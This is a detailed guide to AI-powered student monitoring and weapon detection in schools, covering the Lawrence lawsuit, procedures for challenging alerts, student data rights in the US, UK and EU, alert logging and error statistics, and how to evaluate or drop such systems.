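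Opal Morris was one of the students Lawrence High School called in. According to The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025), security guards took her out of class and administrators questioned her. She told them she had recently uploaded a photography portfolio, and they let her go. She later found that a picture was missing from her school account and worked out for herself that it was a portrait of two girls in tank tops.

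The students later sued. Their complaint, as quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance* (2025), alleges that they discovered their files were gone only by comparing their school accounts with personal backups. It also alleges that administrators made one student describe every image in her portfolio. A student without a backup might never have known which picture was missing, and could not have shown that it was harmless.

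Lawyers who advise student journalists wrote in the Student Press Law Center's *SPLC Letter to LHS Budget* (2024) that, according to the students, school administrators had no way to view the removed images. The lawyers found "seemingly no process" for returning them.

The students got their pictures back after months of pushback, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance* (2024). Editors of the school newspaper feared that Gaggle would expose their sources and asked to meet the district's technology director. He was unavailable for months for personal reasons, and they met with about a dozen administrators in March 2024. The students say that before a second meeting, the district told them they didn't need a lawyer and then brought its own. A week later, it agreed to exempt journalism students from scanning. These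 students had the support of a newspaper and a national legal organization, which a 12-year-old whose drawing is deleted does not have.

One of the editors, Suzana Kennedy, then asked for records of what Gaggle had flagged. After more than a month, administrators told her Gaggle had been blocking their replies, and she eventually got the records through a teacher. A school should therefore accept and answer challenges in a way the software doesn't scan, such as on paper or by phone.

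### A challenge procedure

The procedure below would have spared the Lawrence students most of that. Its suggested time limits are much shorter than the legal ones because a two-day suspension ends long before a 45-day deadline.

| Step | What the school does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Tells the student and a parent that it acted on an alert, and how to challenge it | Same day, or the next school day after an evening alert |
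| 2. Access | Shows them the flagged content, what surrounded it and the reason for the alert | Two school days after they ask |
| 3. Explanation | Hears the student, with a parent or another adult if the student wants one | Before any punishment; otherwise three school days after the challenge |
| 4. Review | Has someone who took no part in the first decision look again | Five school days after the challenge |
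| 5. Written outcome | Gives the decision, the reasons and the next level of appeal | One school day after the review |
| 6. Record | Corrects or deletes the entry, and has the vendor do the same | Five school days after the outcome |
| 7. Files | Restores anything the software removed | One school day after the outcome |
| 8. Word to others | Tells everyone who heard about the alert that it was wrong | Same day as the outcome |

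A school should notify the family when it acts on an alert, such as by questioning the student, calling home, removing a file or adding to the student's record. If the safeguarding lead reads an alert and closes it, no notice is needed. Otherwise, the district in the earlier example, which received about 50 false alerts a week after vendor review, would have to write to about 50 families a week.

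To challenge an alert, a family needs the exact words, the category, the name or role of whoever judged them, and whether the student sent, saved or deleted the text. A label such as "flagged for violence" is not enough. Whether the text was sent can matter a great deal. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, describes an Arizona student, N.M., who was at home drafting an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school unless he got a better one, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), in a brief supporting the family, quotes Gaggle's description of a tool that captures "drafts, and unsent content". A principal who sees only the captured line can't tell whether it was a threat or a joke the student had already deleted.

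N.M.'s principal phoned his mother within an hour. She explained that it was a joke, but the school suspended him anyway, and the family's appeals failed. An explanation is only useful if the person listening is free to change the decision, so a challenge should go to a new reviewer who does not work for the person who made the first decision. A small school could swap reviewers with a neighboring one.

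The reviewer should decide separately whether there was a real concern and whether the school responded reasonably. A student who wrote about wanting to die might accept that the alert was right and still object to a police officer coming to the door. The school should have to justify what it did, so that a challenge doesn't fail just because the student kept no copy of the flagged material.

When a student or family challenges an alert, the school should pause any punishment but keep protective measures in place. If a counselor has arranged to see the student that afternoon, the meeting should go ahead, because some students will deny a real danger.

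Challenges to alerts about suspected sexual images of children need a separate process. Staff shouldn't open or copy the image, or ask the student to resend it as proof, because doing so could break the law. The vendor should lock the file instead of deleting it, make any report the law requires, and have a second trained reviewer check the first reviewer's decision. If the image turns out to be harmless, such as a photo of two girls in tank tops, the vendor can unlock the file. The student may need an extension on any assignment that depends on the file while it is locked.

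### When notice can wait

If a student writes that her stepfather hits her, the school should wait for advice from child protective services before calling or writing to her parents. It should still tell the student what it is doing. Police may also ask a school to delay notice, for example because a suspect could threaten a witness, and the school should get that request in writing.

Like a decision not to call home, each delay needs a written reason and a second person's agreement. It also needs a review date within five school days, so that it doesn't become permanent because nobody remembers to end it. The school shouldn't use the delay to punish a student over evidence that neither the student nor the family has seen.

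### From a short story to a corrected record

In an invented example, 15-year-old Leila is writing a story for English class on a Monday evening. Her narrator, a lighthouse keeper, plans to poison the crew of a supply boat: "By Sunday they'll all have drunk it, and nobody will come looking." The software flags the line as a threat and locks the document. A vendor reviewer sees a method and a day in the line and marks the alert urgent.

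On Tuesday morning, March 2, the assistant principal takes Leila out of class and emails three teachers and the school's police officer. That afternoon Leila and her father receive a notice that names the document and lists everyone who has been told. Her father asks to see the alert. On Wednesday the school shows them the flagged line and the full story it came from, and he challenges the alert by phone.

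On Thursday Leila explains the story to a deputy principal who had no part in the first decision. She brings the assignment sheet, which asks for a crime from the criminal's point of view, and her English teacher confirms it. The deputy principal codes the alert as schoolwork, a false positive. On Friday the family receives this letter:

> We have reviewed the March 1 alert about Leila's story. The story was schoolwork and showed no risk to anyone. The alert was wrong, and we should have asked her English teacher before taking her out of class. We have unlocked the document and told the three teachers and the police officer that the alert was a mistake. By March 12 we will remove the alert from her student record, and the supplier will remove it from its own records and from any risk score. If you disagree, you can appeal to the district office.

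Leila's father wants the school to delete every record of the alert. The school removes it from her file but keeps the entry in its override log, marked as a false positive, until the normal retention period ends. The family might need that entry if the matter came up again. The school doesn't control the police officer's notes, so the deputy principal sends the officer a copy of the letter and asks for a correction.

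### The Lawrence lawsuit

Lawrence had no such procedure. In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the district, alleging that its monitoring violated their First Amendment right to free speech and their Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches and seizures. They object to the district scanning every student's files without suspicion, so correcting individual alerts would not satisfy them. The district defends the software as a safety tool.

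The students soon asked for an emergency order against a ban on the school newspaper covering the lawsuit. In its *Memorandum and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas declined, noting that the school district had already lifted the ban. A challenge policy should say plainly that nobody will be penalized for using it or talking about it.

That fall the district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods without a board vote and argued that the change should end the case. Judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed in April 2026. According to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs in AI surveillance*, she found that the district had changed its vendor but not the practice the students were challenging. The First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district could continue.

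The federal judge removed the school board and two administrators as defendants. She also dismissed graduates' requests for orders against the monitoring because it no longer affects them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026). Students can graduate before a court rules, so a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a school procedure.

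No court has yet ruled on whether the monitoring is constitutional. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reported at the end of September that the case was still heading for a jury trial in January 2027. The students also allege that the district never honored the exemption it promised its journalists in 2024. If so, the school should give the family a written outcome and also confirm that it has carried out each promise.

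### Two fights over records

The students have won on a narrower point, access to public records. On October 30, 2025, student journalists requested contracts, settings and messages about the change of software under the Kansas Open Records Act, which gives agencies three business days to respond. The Budget (2026), the Lawrence High newspaper, published a timeline of what followed. Three months later, the district quoted a fee of $12,815. On April 8, 2026, Vratil ruled that the district had broken the law and gave it until April 13 to explain its searches and justify anything it withheld. The district produced its first documents a day after that deadline.

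In June Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith. In July she ordered it to pay the students $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). That is nearly nine times the fee it had tried to charge. The award penalizes the district for how it handled the request and is not a ruling on whether the monitoring is lawful.

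A similar attempt in Texas failed. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, asked the Grapevine-Colleyville school district for records about its monitoring. The district withheld information about the keywords and websites it monitors or blocks, claiming that disclosure would endanger its computer network. The institute objected that the district had given no basis for this claim, and sued in March 2025. The trial court ruled for the district a year later and the case is now over, according to the institute's *Knight Institute v. Grapevine-Colleyville Independent School District*.

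The two cases involved different state laws and different kinds of records, so the results don't conflict. But a parent who wants to know why software flagged a child can't rely on a public records request. Asking for the child's own record is better, because the school can disclose it without releasing its whole keyword list.

### Rights in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the main law on student records, covers schools that receive federal education funds. A school must let parents see their child's education records within 45 days of a request, and this right passes to the student at 18. Education records include material about the student that someone else keeps for the school, so an alert on a vendor's dashboard should count. A school may not destroy a record while a request to see it is pending, so parents should ask in writing as soon as they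 hear of an alert, before the vendor's deletion date.

Parents can also ask the school to amend a record that is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of the student's privacy. If the school refuses, it must offer a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome. Parents who lose can add a statement, which the school must keep with the record and disclose along with it. Parents can use this right to correct facts but not to reopen the school's judgments. Leila's father could use it to correct an entry saying that she had threatened her classmates. A parent whose child did make a threat could not use it to argue that five days' suspension was too long.

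FERPA doesn't require a school to announce that an alert exists, restore a deleted photograph or tell the police about a mistake. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that families can't sue under FERPA, but they can complain to the US Department of Education, and the federal government can take a district to court. The United States' *Complaint* (2026) against Kansas City, Kansas Public Schools, for example, accuses the district of keeping students' gender transitions from their parents. That case doesn't involve monitoring software, but a school that wants to withhold an alert because it would out a student should consult a lawyer first, since FERPA has no general exception for a student who fears a parent's reaction.

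A student facing suspension from a public school has a constitutional right to be heard. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that before a suspension of ten days or fewer, the school must tell the student the accusation. If the student denies it, the school must explain its evidence and listen to the student's side. Telling the student only that the system flagged them hardly explains the evidence. But the hearing can be a short conversation minutes after the incident, with no lawyer or witnesses, and it can follow the suspension if the student's presence is dangerous.

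*Goss* did not decide what procedures longer suspensions require. In a Missouri case about off-campus behavior, the school district's *Defs Memo Opposing Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that no binding precedent requires trial-like procedures. The district says it still gave the student a board hearing where her lawyer could cross-examine witnesses. A family whose child faces months out of school because of an alert should ask for at least a hearing with cross-examination.

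Whether the school could punish the student at all is a separate question from whether the student had a right to a hearing. Dunn thinks N.M. has a strong case because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that schools have only limited power over what students say off campus. The case is before a state trial court in Arizona, which will have to consider whether a joke typed at home on a school laptop counts as off-campus speech.

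None of these rights lets a family opt out of monitoring. When a Lawrence parent tried to in 2024, the deputy superintendent replied that federal and state law required the district to monitor its devices, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Students allege continued unconstitutional AI digital monitoring* (2025). The federal law he cited, the Children's Internet Protection Act, calls for schools to monitor what minors do online, but the Student Press Law Center argues that it does not require them to scan students' stored documents.

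### Rights in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Data protection law gives students in the UK and the EU broader rights than FERPA does. They can ask to see the data a school holds about them and have errors corrected. In some circumstances, they can also have data erased or object to its use. These rights apply whether a person or a program made the decision. The school normally has one month to answer, and up to two more if the request is complex. A child who understands these rights can use them without a parent.

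Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, schools need to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search for the data, so a family should name the alert and its date instead of asking for everything. Since June 2026, the Act has also required organizations to give people a way to complain to them directly about the use of their data, acknowledge each complaint within 30 days and report the outcome. A school could use the procedure above to meet that duty. In England, a school can withhold data about suspected child abuse from a parent if disclosing it would not be in the child's best interests.

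Rules on automated decisions offer families less protection than many might expect. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally protects people only from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When an exception based on a contract or consent applies, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

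Suppose software gives a message a score of 91, a vendor reviewer agrees that it looks serious, and a principal suspends the student. The principal made the decision, so it was not solely automated and Article 22 probably doesn't apply, even if the principal would never have acted without the score. If the software had locked the student out of a school account at a score of 90 before anyone reviewed the message, Article 22 might apply, but the student would still have to show that losing the account was serious enough.

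The rule may still apply when a human merely clicks "confirm". In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organization "draws strongly" on it. A family could therefore ask how long the reviewer spent on the alert, what else the reviewer read and how often reviewers disagree with the software. If the reviewer spent a few seconds and read nothing else, and reviewers never disagree with the software, the family has a good argument that no human really decided.

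UK law now includes this test, treating a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". In February 2026 the UK also relaxed its general restriction on such decisions. Organizations can make them more freely, as long as they tell the people affected and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including data about health or sexual orientation, and would probably cover a suicide-risk score.

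Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a human made the decision. But it covers only high-risk systems, and most school safety monitoring is not classified as high-risk. A student accused of cheating because of an exam-monitoring alert could use Article 86, but a student suspended over a flagged message usually could not. If a principal read the message before deciding on the suspension, Article 22 of the GDPR wouldn't help either, and the student would have to rely on the ordinary rights to see and correct the data.

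### Workload and confidentiality

A challenge procedure could take only a few hours of staff time a week, though schools worry that it will overwhelm staff who already have too many alerts. Suppose the district that receives 93 alerts a week acts on 60 of them, and one in ten of those leads to a challenge. If four of the six challenges end after a ten-minute conversation and a one-line email, and the other two take two hours each, the total is under five hours a week for a district of 20,000 students. If a district faced far more challenges than this, it would know that it was acting on too many bad alerts.

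The Lawrence school district gave workload and privacy as reasons for its slow answer to the records requests. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* reports that the superintendent testified that the requests were broader than any the district had received, and that she was concerned about protecting students. Judge Vratil replied that the law lets agencies black out sensitive details and object to unreasonable requests, but that the district had waited months to justify its concerns. A school with a good reason for delay should give it before the deadline.

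Still, the privacy concern was real. The Budget reports that the documents the district eventually released included students' email addresses by mistake. An alert can be even more sensitive, because a flagged group chat may contain private information about several other children. The school should show the student's own words in full, summarize what the others wrote, and have a second person check the copy before releasing it. FERPA likewise limits parents to information about their own child.

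A classmate who reported a worrying message is harder to protect, because the details alone may reveal who reported it. The school can usually describe the concern without saying how it arose. If it can't explain the evidence fairly without identifying the classmate, it should avoid punishing the student on that evidence alone, though it can still offer help.

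## Checking the system in use and deciding whether to keep it

To judge whether a system as a whole is worth keeping, a school needs a record of every alert, made at the time. Correcting alerts one at a time isn't enough. In October 2026, a student who had brought a gun into Kalamazoo Central High School in Michigan claimed that the weapon detectors had gone off, but the district said they hadn't (Symonds, 2026, *KPS says Kalamazoo Central's weapon detectors did not detect firearm*). Either the system missed the gun, as the district's account implies, or it worked and an adult let the gun through. These failures need different remedies, and a time-stamped log would show which one the school needs.

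### The alert log

One line per alert is enough. The entry below is invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Alert | No. 1147, October 6, 9:14 p.m., shared document |
| Category | Self-harm |
| System rating | High (score 84, threshold 70, model version 4.2) |
| Staff decision and reason | Deputy lead downgraded it to medium: low mood, no plan |
| Outcome | Counselor met the student on October 7; real concern, new action |
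| Time taken | First look after 11 minutes; 35 minutes of staff time in all |
| Challenge | Parent asked for an explanation on October 9; school gave it on October 12 |

The model version is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can tell later whether an update changed the error rates.

The log should give the alert's number and leave the student's words in the monitoring system, so that releasing the log doesn't expose them. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that Vancouver Public Schools in Washington state accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. The reporters had asked for records about the district's monitoring, and those records included links to Gaggle's screenshots, which had no password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that staff can respond quickly from their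 phones at night.

In England, the Department for Education's *Filtering and monitoring* standard calls for weekly reports and a documented process that records each incident, the action taken and the outcome. It doesn't mention the system's rating, which a school needs in order to count overrides.

### Figures for governors or the board

A board needs only a page of totals each term, not the full log. The example below is for an invented district that had 240 alerts over four months, all of them resolved.

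| Figure | This term |
|---|---|
| Alerts confirmed as real concerns | 80 of 240 (33%; plausible range 28–40%) |
| Confirmed alerts that led to new action | 24 |
| Known missed detections | 5, all reported by staff |
| Overrides | 160 cancelled, 7 downgraded, 6 upgraded (72% of alerts) |
| Time to first look | Median 25 minutes; slowest 5% over 4 hours |
| Challenges | 9 made, 6 upheld |
| Police visits | 2, one of them after a false positive |
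| Staff time | 61 hours |

The second row best shows whether the system is useful, because it leaves out students the school was already helping. The five missed detections are only those that somebody noticed, so the board should consider them alongside the latest results from planted tests. In a small school, reporting even one police visit could identify a student, so the public version should leave out the number of police visits.

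### Why one month proves little

Suppose staff confirm 20 of 60 alerts in October. Precision is 33 percent, but with so few alerts the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 46 percent. In November the school changes its settings, and staff confirm 26 of 60, or 43 percent. The increase could be due to chance, because two months would differ by at least that much about one time in four even if nothing had changed.

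The school would need about 370 alerts before the change and 370 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 33 to 43 percent. At 60 alerts a month, that would take about six months before the change and six months after. This assumes that every alert is independent, so the school would need longer if, for example, one unhappy student sets off eight of them.

Schools can get an answer sooner by pooling their results. If ten schools together confirm 200 of 600 alerts in a month, the interval narrows to about 30 to 37 percent. The schools should use the same product version, settings and outcome codes. They should also add up their counts instead of averaging their percentages, so that a school with five alerts doesn't count as much as one with 200.

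Pooled figures can also mislead. In the example below, precision rises at both schools but falls when their results are combined, because the school with more false positives produces three times as many alerts as before.

| | Autumn | Spring |
|---|---|---|
| School A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |
| School B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 66 of 300 (22%) |
| Both | 70 of 200 (35%) | 118 of 400 (30%) |

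An academy trust or district should therefore keep each school's figures next to the total.

### Reading override rates

When staff cancel 40 of 60 alerts, the cancellation rate is 67 percent and the precision is 33 percent, but both figures come from the same staff decisions. Precision would be zero if a lead cancelled every alert unread and 100 percent if the lead approved every alert, regardless of how good the software was.

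An override rate near zero is a warning sign. Real concerns are rare, so it's unlikely that nearly every alert is right. The more likely explanations are automation bias and paperwork that makes overriding burdensome. A rate near 100 percent is also a warning sign, because it means either that almost none of the alerts are useful or that staff have alert fatigue.

The time column helps tell these apart. If the lead typically cancels an alert within eight seconds, they aren't reading the conversation around it. A better check is to have a colleague reread 20 cancelled and 20 upheld alerts each term without seeing the first decision. If the colleague agrees with nearly all the cancellations, the software is at fault. Upgrades are worth checking separately, because a year without any suggests that staff see overriding only as a way to cancel alerts.

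There is no correct override rate, and a school shouldn't set a target for one, because staff would start cancelling or keeping alerts to meet it.

### Sending errors back to the vendor

*Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* says schools should know how to report and escalate both kinds of error to the provider. A false positive is easy to report because the alert has a number. For a missed detection, the school has to supply the time, the app, the device and as much of the wording as the provider needs, without the student's name. To escalate a problem, the school also needs to know whom to call if the first report gets no answer.

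When replying to the school about a miss, the vendor should say whether a gap in coverage, a low score or a reviewer's decision caused it. If the vendor says only "we have improved our detection", the school can't tell whether to expect the same miss again.

Labeling errors can also carry over into the next model. In its 2021 letter to US senators, Gaggle said it trained its models on sets averaging 45 million items, labeled by its own safety team as concerning or not relevant, and tested them on another 25 million. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a cry for help and nobody corrects the label, the next model will be trained to ignore messages like it. The test won't reveal the problem if its labels contain the same mistake. A school reporting a miss should ask the vendor to correct the label as well as the alert.

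When a vendor offers to fix a false positive, the school should ask what else the fix would let through.

### Retesting after an update

Gaggle told the senators that it updated its models every four to eight weeks. If a school tests such a system every September, the version it tested may have been replaced by November.

The full test with planted messages can stay annual if the school repeats a short one after each major update. The short test should use the same messages, and the school should compare the results message by message. Suppose the old version found 48 of 60 and the new one finds 52, catching six that the old one missed but missing two that it caught. That is weak evidence of improvement, because a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen by chance nearly three times in ten. The school should still review the two newly missed messages and, if both are disclosures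 of abuse, call the vendor that day. It should also replace some of the messages each year, in case the vendor has tuned the software to them.

### England's annual review

Since September 1, 2026, England's statutory safeguarding guidance has called on governing bodies to have the effectiveness of filtering and monitoring reviewed "at least once every academic year" (Department for Education, *KCSIE 2026*, 2026, paragraph 171). The senior leader responsible for these systems carries out the review, with support from the safeguarding lead and IT staff. The 2025 version called only for regular reviews, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *KCSiE 2026*.

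Summaries of the change can make it sound stricter than it is. LGfL's *KCSIE 2026*, which promotes the organization's own audit tool, describes governors as required to "review and document" effectiveness. The guidance paragraph itself uses "should", which means that schools need a good reason to do otherwise. The record it describes covers checks that *filtering* works on internet-connected devices in all relevant locations, but not monitoring errors. The paragraph also doesn't define effectiveness, so a school could review its monitoring software just by confirming that it is installed and switched on.

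Other guidance fills part of the gap. The *Filtering and monitoring* standard tells schools to record the results of the review, and to review again after a major software update or when they identify a safeguarding risk. *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* adds checks after incidents, recording the location, device, user, result and any action. Paragraph 171 also asks governors to weigh costs against safeguarding risks, so the guidance allows schools to review whether the software is worth its price.

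### How Gaggle counts lives saved

The best-known figure for the benefits of monitoring comes from a vendor. Gaggle's *Navigating an Ongoing Mental Health Crisis in Students* estimates that its alerts saved the lives of 5,790 students between 2018 and 2023. Gaggle issued 98,611 alerts about imminent threats over that period, or about 17 for each life it estimates it saved. Of those alerts, 43,579 were about suicide or self-harm.

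Older company publications indicate how Gaggle counts lives saved. Yoegel (2017), in *Saving Students' Lives*, writes that Gaggle's safety team had started counting the lives it saved by alerting schools to imminent suicide threats, and had reached 122 that school year. A Gaggle press release (2019) describes the 722 students saved in 2018–19 as "actively planning or attempting suicide". Gaggle seems to count the students in serious danger whom it reported to a school. Calling all of them saved assumes that every one would have died without the alert, and that no friend, parent or teacher would have stepped in.

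A rough calculation shows how much that assumption matters. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) claims 1,088 lives saved in the 2024–25 school year. Its software covers about 6 million students. Gaggle's letter to the senators puts suicides among Americans aged 12 to 24 at just over 6,000 a year. About 56 million people are that age, so one would expect about 650 suicides a year among 6 million of them. Gaggle is claiming to have prevented far more deaths than would normally occur. Districts that buy Gaggle may have more students at risk, and the total may include threats of violence. Even so, most of the students it counted would probably have survived anyway.

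EFF, the digital-rights group that examined GoGuardian's flags, calls Gaggle's metrics "shaky". That's fair, but a bad estimate of Gaggle's benefit isn't evidence that it has none.

### What staff and students report

School officials have described cases in which an alert very likely saved a life. The most convincing in Gaggle's letter comes from Chris Taylor, principal of Keene High School. He got an alert about a student one Friday evening while the student information system was down. He raced to the school with the assistant principal and the police chief to find a paper copy of her parents' phone number. The girl's mother reached her as she was about to swallow a bottle of pills. Taylor said the mother "had no idea how much she was struggling".

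Cases like this show that monitoring can work, but not how often it does, and nobody collects cases where it failed as carefully. The school district in Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24. Officials there told Bryan and Lurye that they believed Gaggle had saved lives but didn't track how well it worked.

Staff surveys have the same limit. When Durham Public Schools in North Carolina piloted Gaggle in 2021, most staff found it helpful. But the school board voted to drop it in 2023, after hearing about a student whom an alert had outed and another who was "blindsided" when a private disclosure reached officials. The staff and the board could both have been right, since the survey measured usefulness to adults and the board was weighing the harm to students.

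Students may also change what they write. A Vancouver counselor told Bryan and Lurye that Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. But a middle school student near Seattle who was possibly being trafficked wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them, as a way of asking for help. An alert log includes that student's messages, but not what other students hid with a workaround or stopped searching for.

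### The trial nobody has run

Bryan and Lurye reported in March 2025 that no independent research had shown that monitoring measurably reduces student suicide or violence. They quote a 2023 study by RAND, a research organization, which found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks and no comprehensive research on how these programs affect youth suicide prevention. EFF cites the study as showing that monitoring may do more harm than good, but scant evidence of risks doesn't support that conclusion. No controlled study of the effect on suicide or violence seems to exist.

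To test whether monitoring helps students, researchers could randomly divide districts that want it into two equal groups. One group would start monitoring now, and the other would spend the same money on counselors for two years. Simply comparing districts that use monitoring with those that don't wouldn't show whether it helps, because a district may buy the software after a student's death, when the number of deaths would probably fall anyway. Researchers would compare the two groups using hospital records and anonymous student surveys. They couldn't compare alerts, since only one group would have them. They should also count police visits, involuntary examinations and how often students ask an adult for help.

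The difficulty is the number of students a trial would need. If 10 in 100,000 students would die by suicide each year and monitoring prevented a fifth of those deaths, a one-year trial would need about 3.5 million students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Self-harm that leads to hospital treatment is much more common. If it affected 300 in 100,000 students, about 120,000 per group might be enough to detect the same proportional reduction, though researchers would need more to allow for students at the same school having similar risks. One state could run a trial that large, and vendors already have contracts covering many more students.

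### Hempfield's weapon detector

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania shows how a school can try a product and drop it. In December 2025 it joined a pilot of Wi-AI, made by the Pittsburgh company CurvePoint, which looks for concealed guns by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reports that installation was free, the fee would be $60,000 a year, and districts would sign a full contract only if the system met certain performance requirements.

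CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, told CBS News that the model was 95 percent accurate, with about a 4 percent false positive rate in testing. He called those "great numbers," but they aren't great for a school entrance, as the district could have worked out before anyone installed a sensor. If 4 percent of the people who walk in without a gun set off an alert, a school of 1,500 students will get about 60 false alarms every morning, or 10,800 in a 180-day year. If one student a year brought a gun, roughly one alert in 10,000 would be real.

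The detector did worse in practice. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that it confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and that the school had switched it off by mid-November 2026. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," said the superintendent, Mark Holtzman. Smith blamed "environmental challenges" and described Hempfield as a test site, never an operational deployment. The district is getting a refund.

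Hempfield made several good decisions. It tied the contract to performance, could recover its money, and kept its OpenGate walk-through detectors running, so switching off Wi-AI didn't leave the doors unguarded. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reports that the district was already buying more OpenGate detectors for all five elementary schools, at a cost of $121,000. The published accounts don't cover how many false alerts there were or what happened to the students who set them off.

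A trial without live alerts would protect those students. The new detector runs and records what it would have flagged, but nobody stops a student because of those results. Afterwards the school compares them with what the existing detectors and bag searches found. To measure missed detections, police officers can carry unloaded guns through the doors when the building is empty. A few weeks of this would have revealed the problem with binders. The trial wouldn't show how staff respond to alerts, so the school would still need a short live trial before relying on the system.

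A fully silent trial is much harder to defend for software that reads messages, because it could record a suicide plan that no one sees until the trial ends. Instead, the vendor can run the software on old messages with names removed, or one trained person can read the alerts during the trial and act only on those that suggest immediate danger.

### When to adjust, suspend or stop

Before the system goes live, a school should write down its criteria for deciding whether to keep it. Afterwards the school will have spent money and defended the purchase in public, and it can make any result look acceptable.

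| Decision | Grounds | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust | One category or group of students accounts for most false positives over a term; staff miss their time limits two weeks running | Change the threshold or the staffing, then retest |
| Suspend | A safeguard fails and a student is searched, arrested or hospitalized over a false positive; an update fails the retest | Turn off the affected part until someone has found and fixed the cause |
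| End | Results stay below the agreed minimum after two terms of adjustments; a year passes in which no alert told staff anything new; the vendor won't supply the data to judge | Use the exit clause, export the log and tell families |

Before concluding that the system falls short of a required minimum, the school has to rule out chance, as it would with a minimum in a contract. If the school requires at least 40 percent of alerts to be confirmed, 20 out of 60 doesn't prove that the system falls short, but 200 out of 600 does, even though both rates are about 33 percent.

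Suspending a system can also put students at risk. The school should tell families the date it will be turned off, and add counselor hours or staff at the doors while it is off. Often it is enough to suspend one part, such as automatic messages to the police.

A single incident can justify ending use if it shows that the system can't do what the school bought it for. After a stabbing, the school district in Utica, New York, shelved a $3.7 million Evolv system and bought much cheaper metal detectors, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). But when Evolv had to let 65 districts end their contracts early, only five asked to, according to Education Week (2026). The other 60 may have been satisfied, or they may have had no replacement.

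### Keeping an imperfect system or paying for people

The best argument for keeping an imperfect system is that it sometimes detects what nobody else does. In March 2026, police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old student after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack, Education Week reports. Even a system that misses half of all guns can be useful for the ones it finds. Text monitoring is also cheap and works at midnight, when counselors are asleep. Vancouver pays $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of employing one extra counselor, who couldn't get to know all of the district's roughly 22,000 students.

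The argument for replacing the system is that students still need help after they are identified. A counselor can notice a problem and then spend months helping with it, even if the student never types anything about how they feel. Isabelle Barbour, a public health consultant quoted by EFF, argues that a positive school climate lets children talk to caring adults about what they need, and that this helps everyone, not only those in crisis. Supporters of this view should be asked for the same evidence as vendors, because an extra counselor with a caseload of 500 may not find many suicidal students either.

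A school that uses weapon detectors may still have to pay for staff. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 of the state's school systems and found that staffing was the largest operating cost and the main barrier to adoption. A walk-through lane needs at least two people, and a person has to verify every alert, so a district that can't staff the lanes would be paying for alerts that nobody checks. Walk-through detectors that use AI cost an average of $100,000 each, compared with $17,500 for those without it.

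A district can use the log to estimate how much it spends for each additional student helped. Suppose it pays $109,000 a year for monitoring, and 60 alerts a year each lead staff to help a student they wouldn't otherwise have helped. That is about $1,800 per student, plus the hours spent on false positives. If the district's counselors have time for those 60 students, the software is probably worth keeping. If they already have a waiting list, the money would do more good paying for another counselor.

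Tip lines, which let students report a worry about a classmate, are a cheaper alternative. Classmates know context that software lacks, and they hear what people say at lunch and on private phones. But a tip line works only if a friend knows about the problem and is willing to report it. Someone also has to answer it at night, and students can use it to get someone they dislike in trouble. A school that runs one should log tips with the same outcome codes as alerts. After a year, the board could compare the tip line and the monitoring software by students found, false alarms, and cost.
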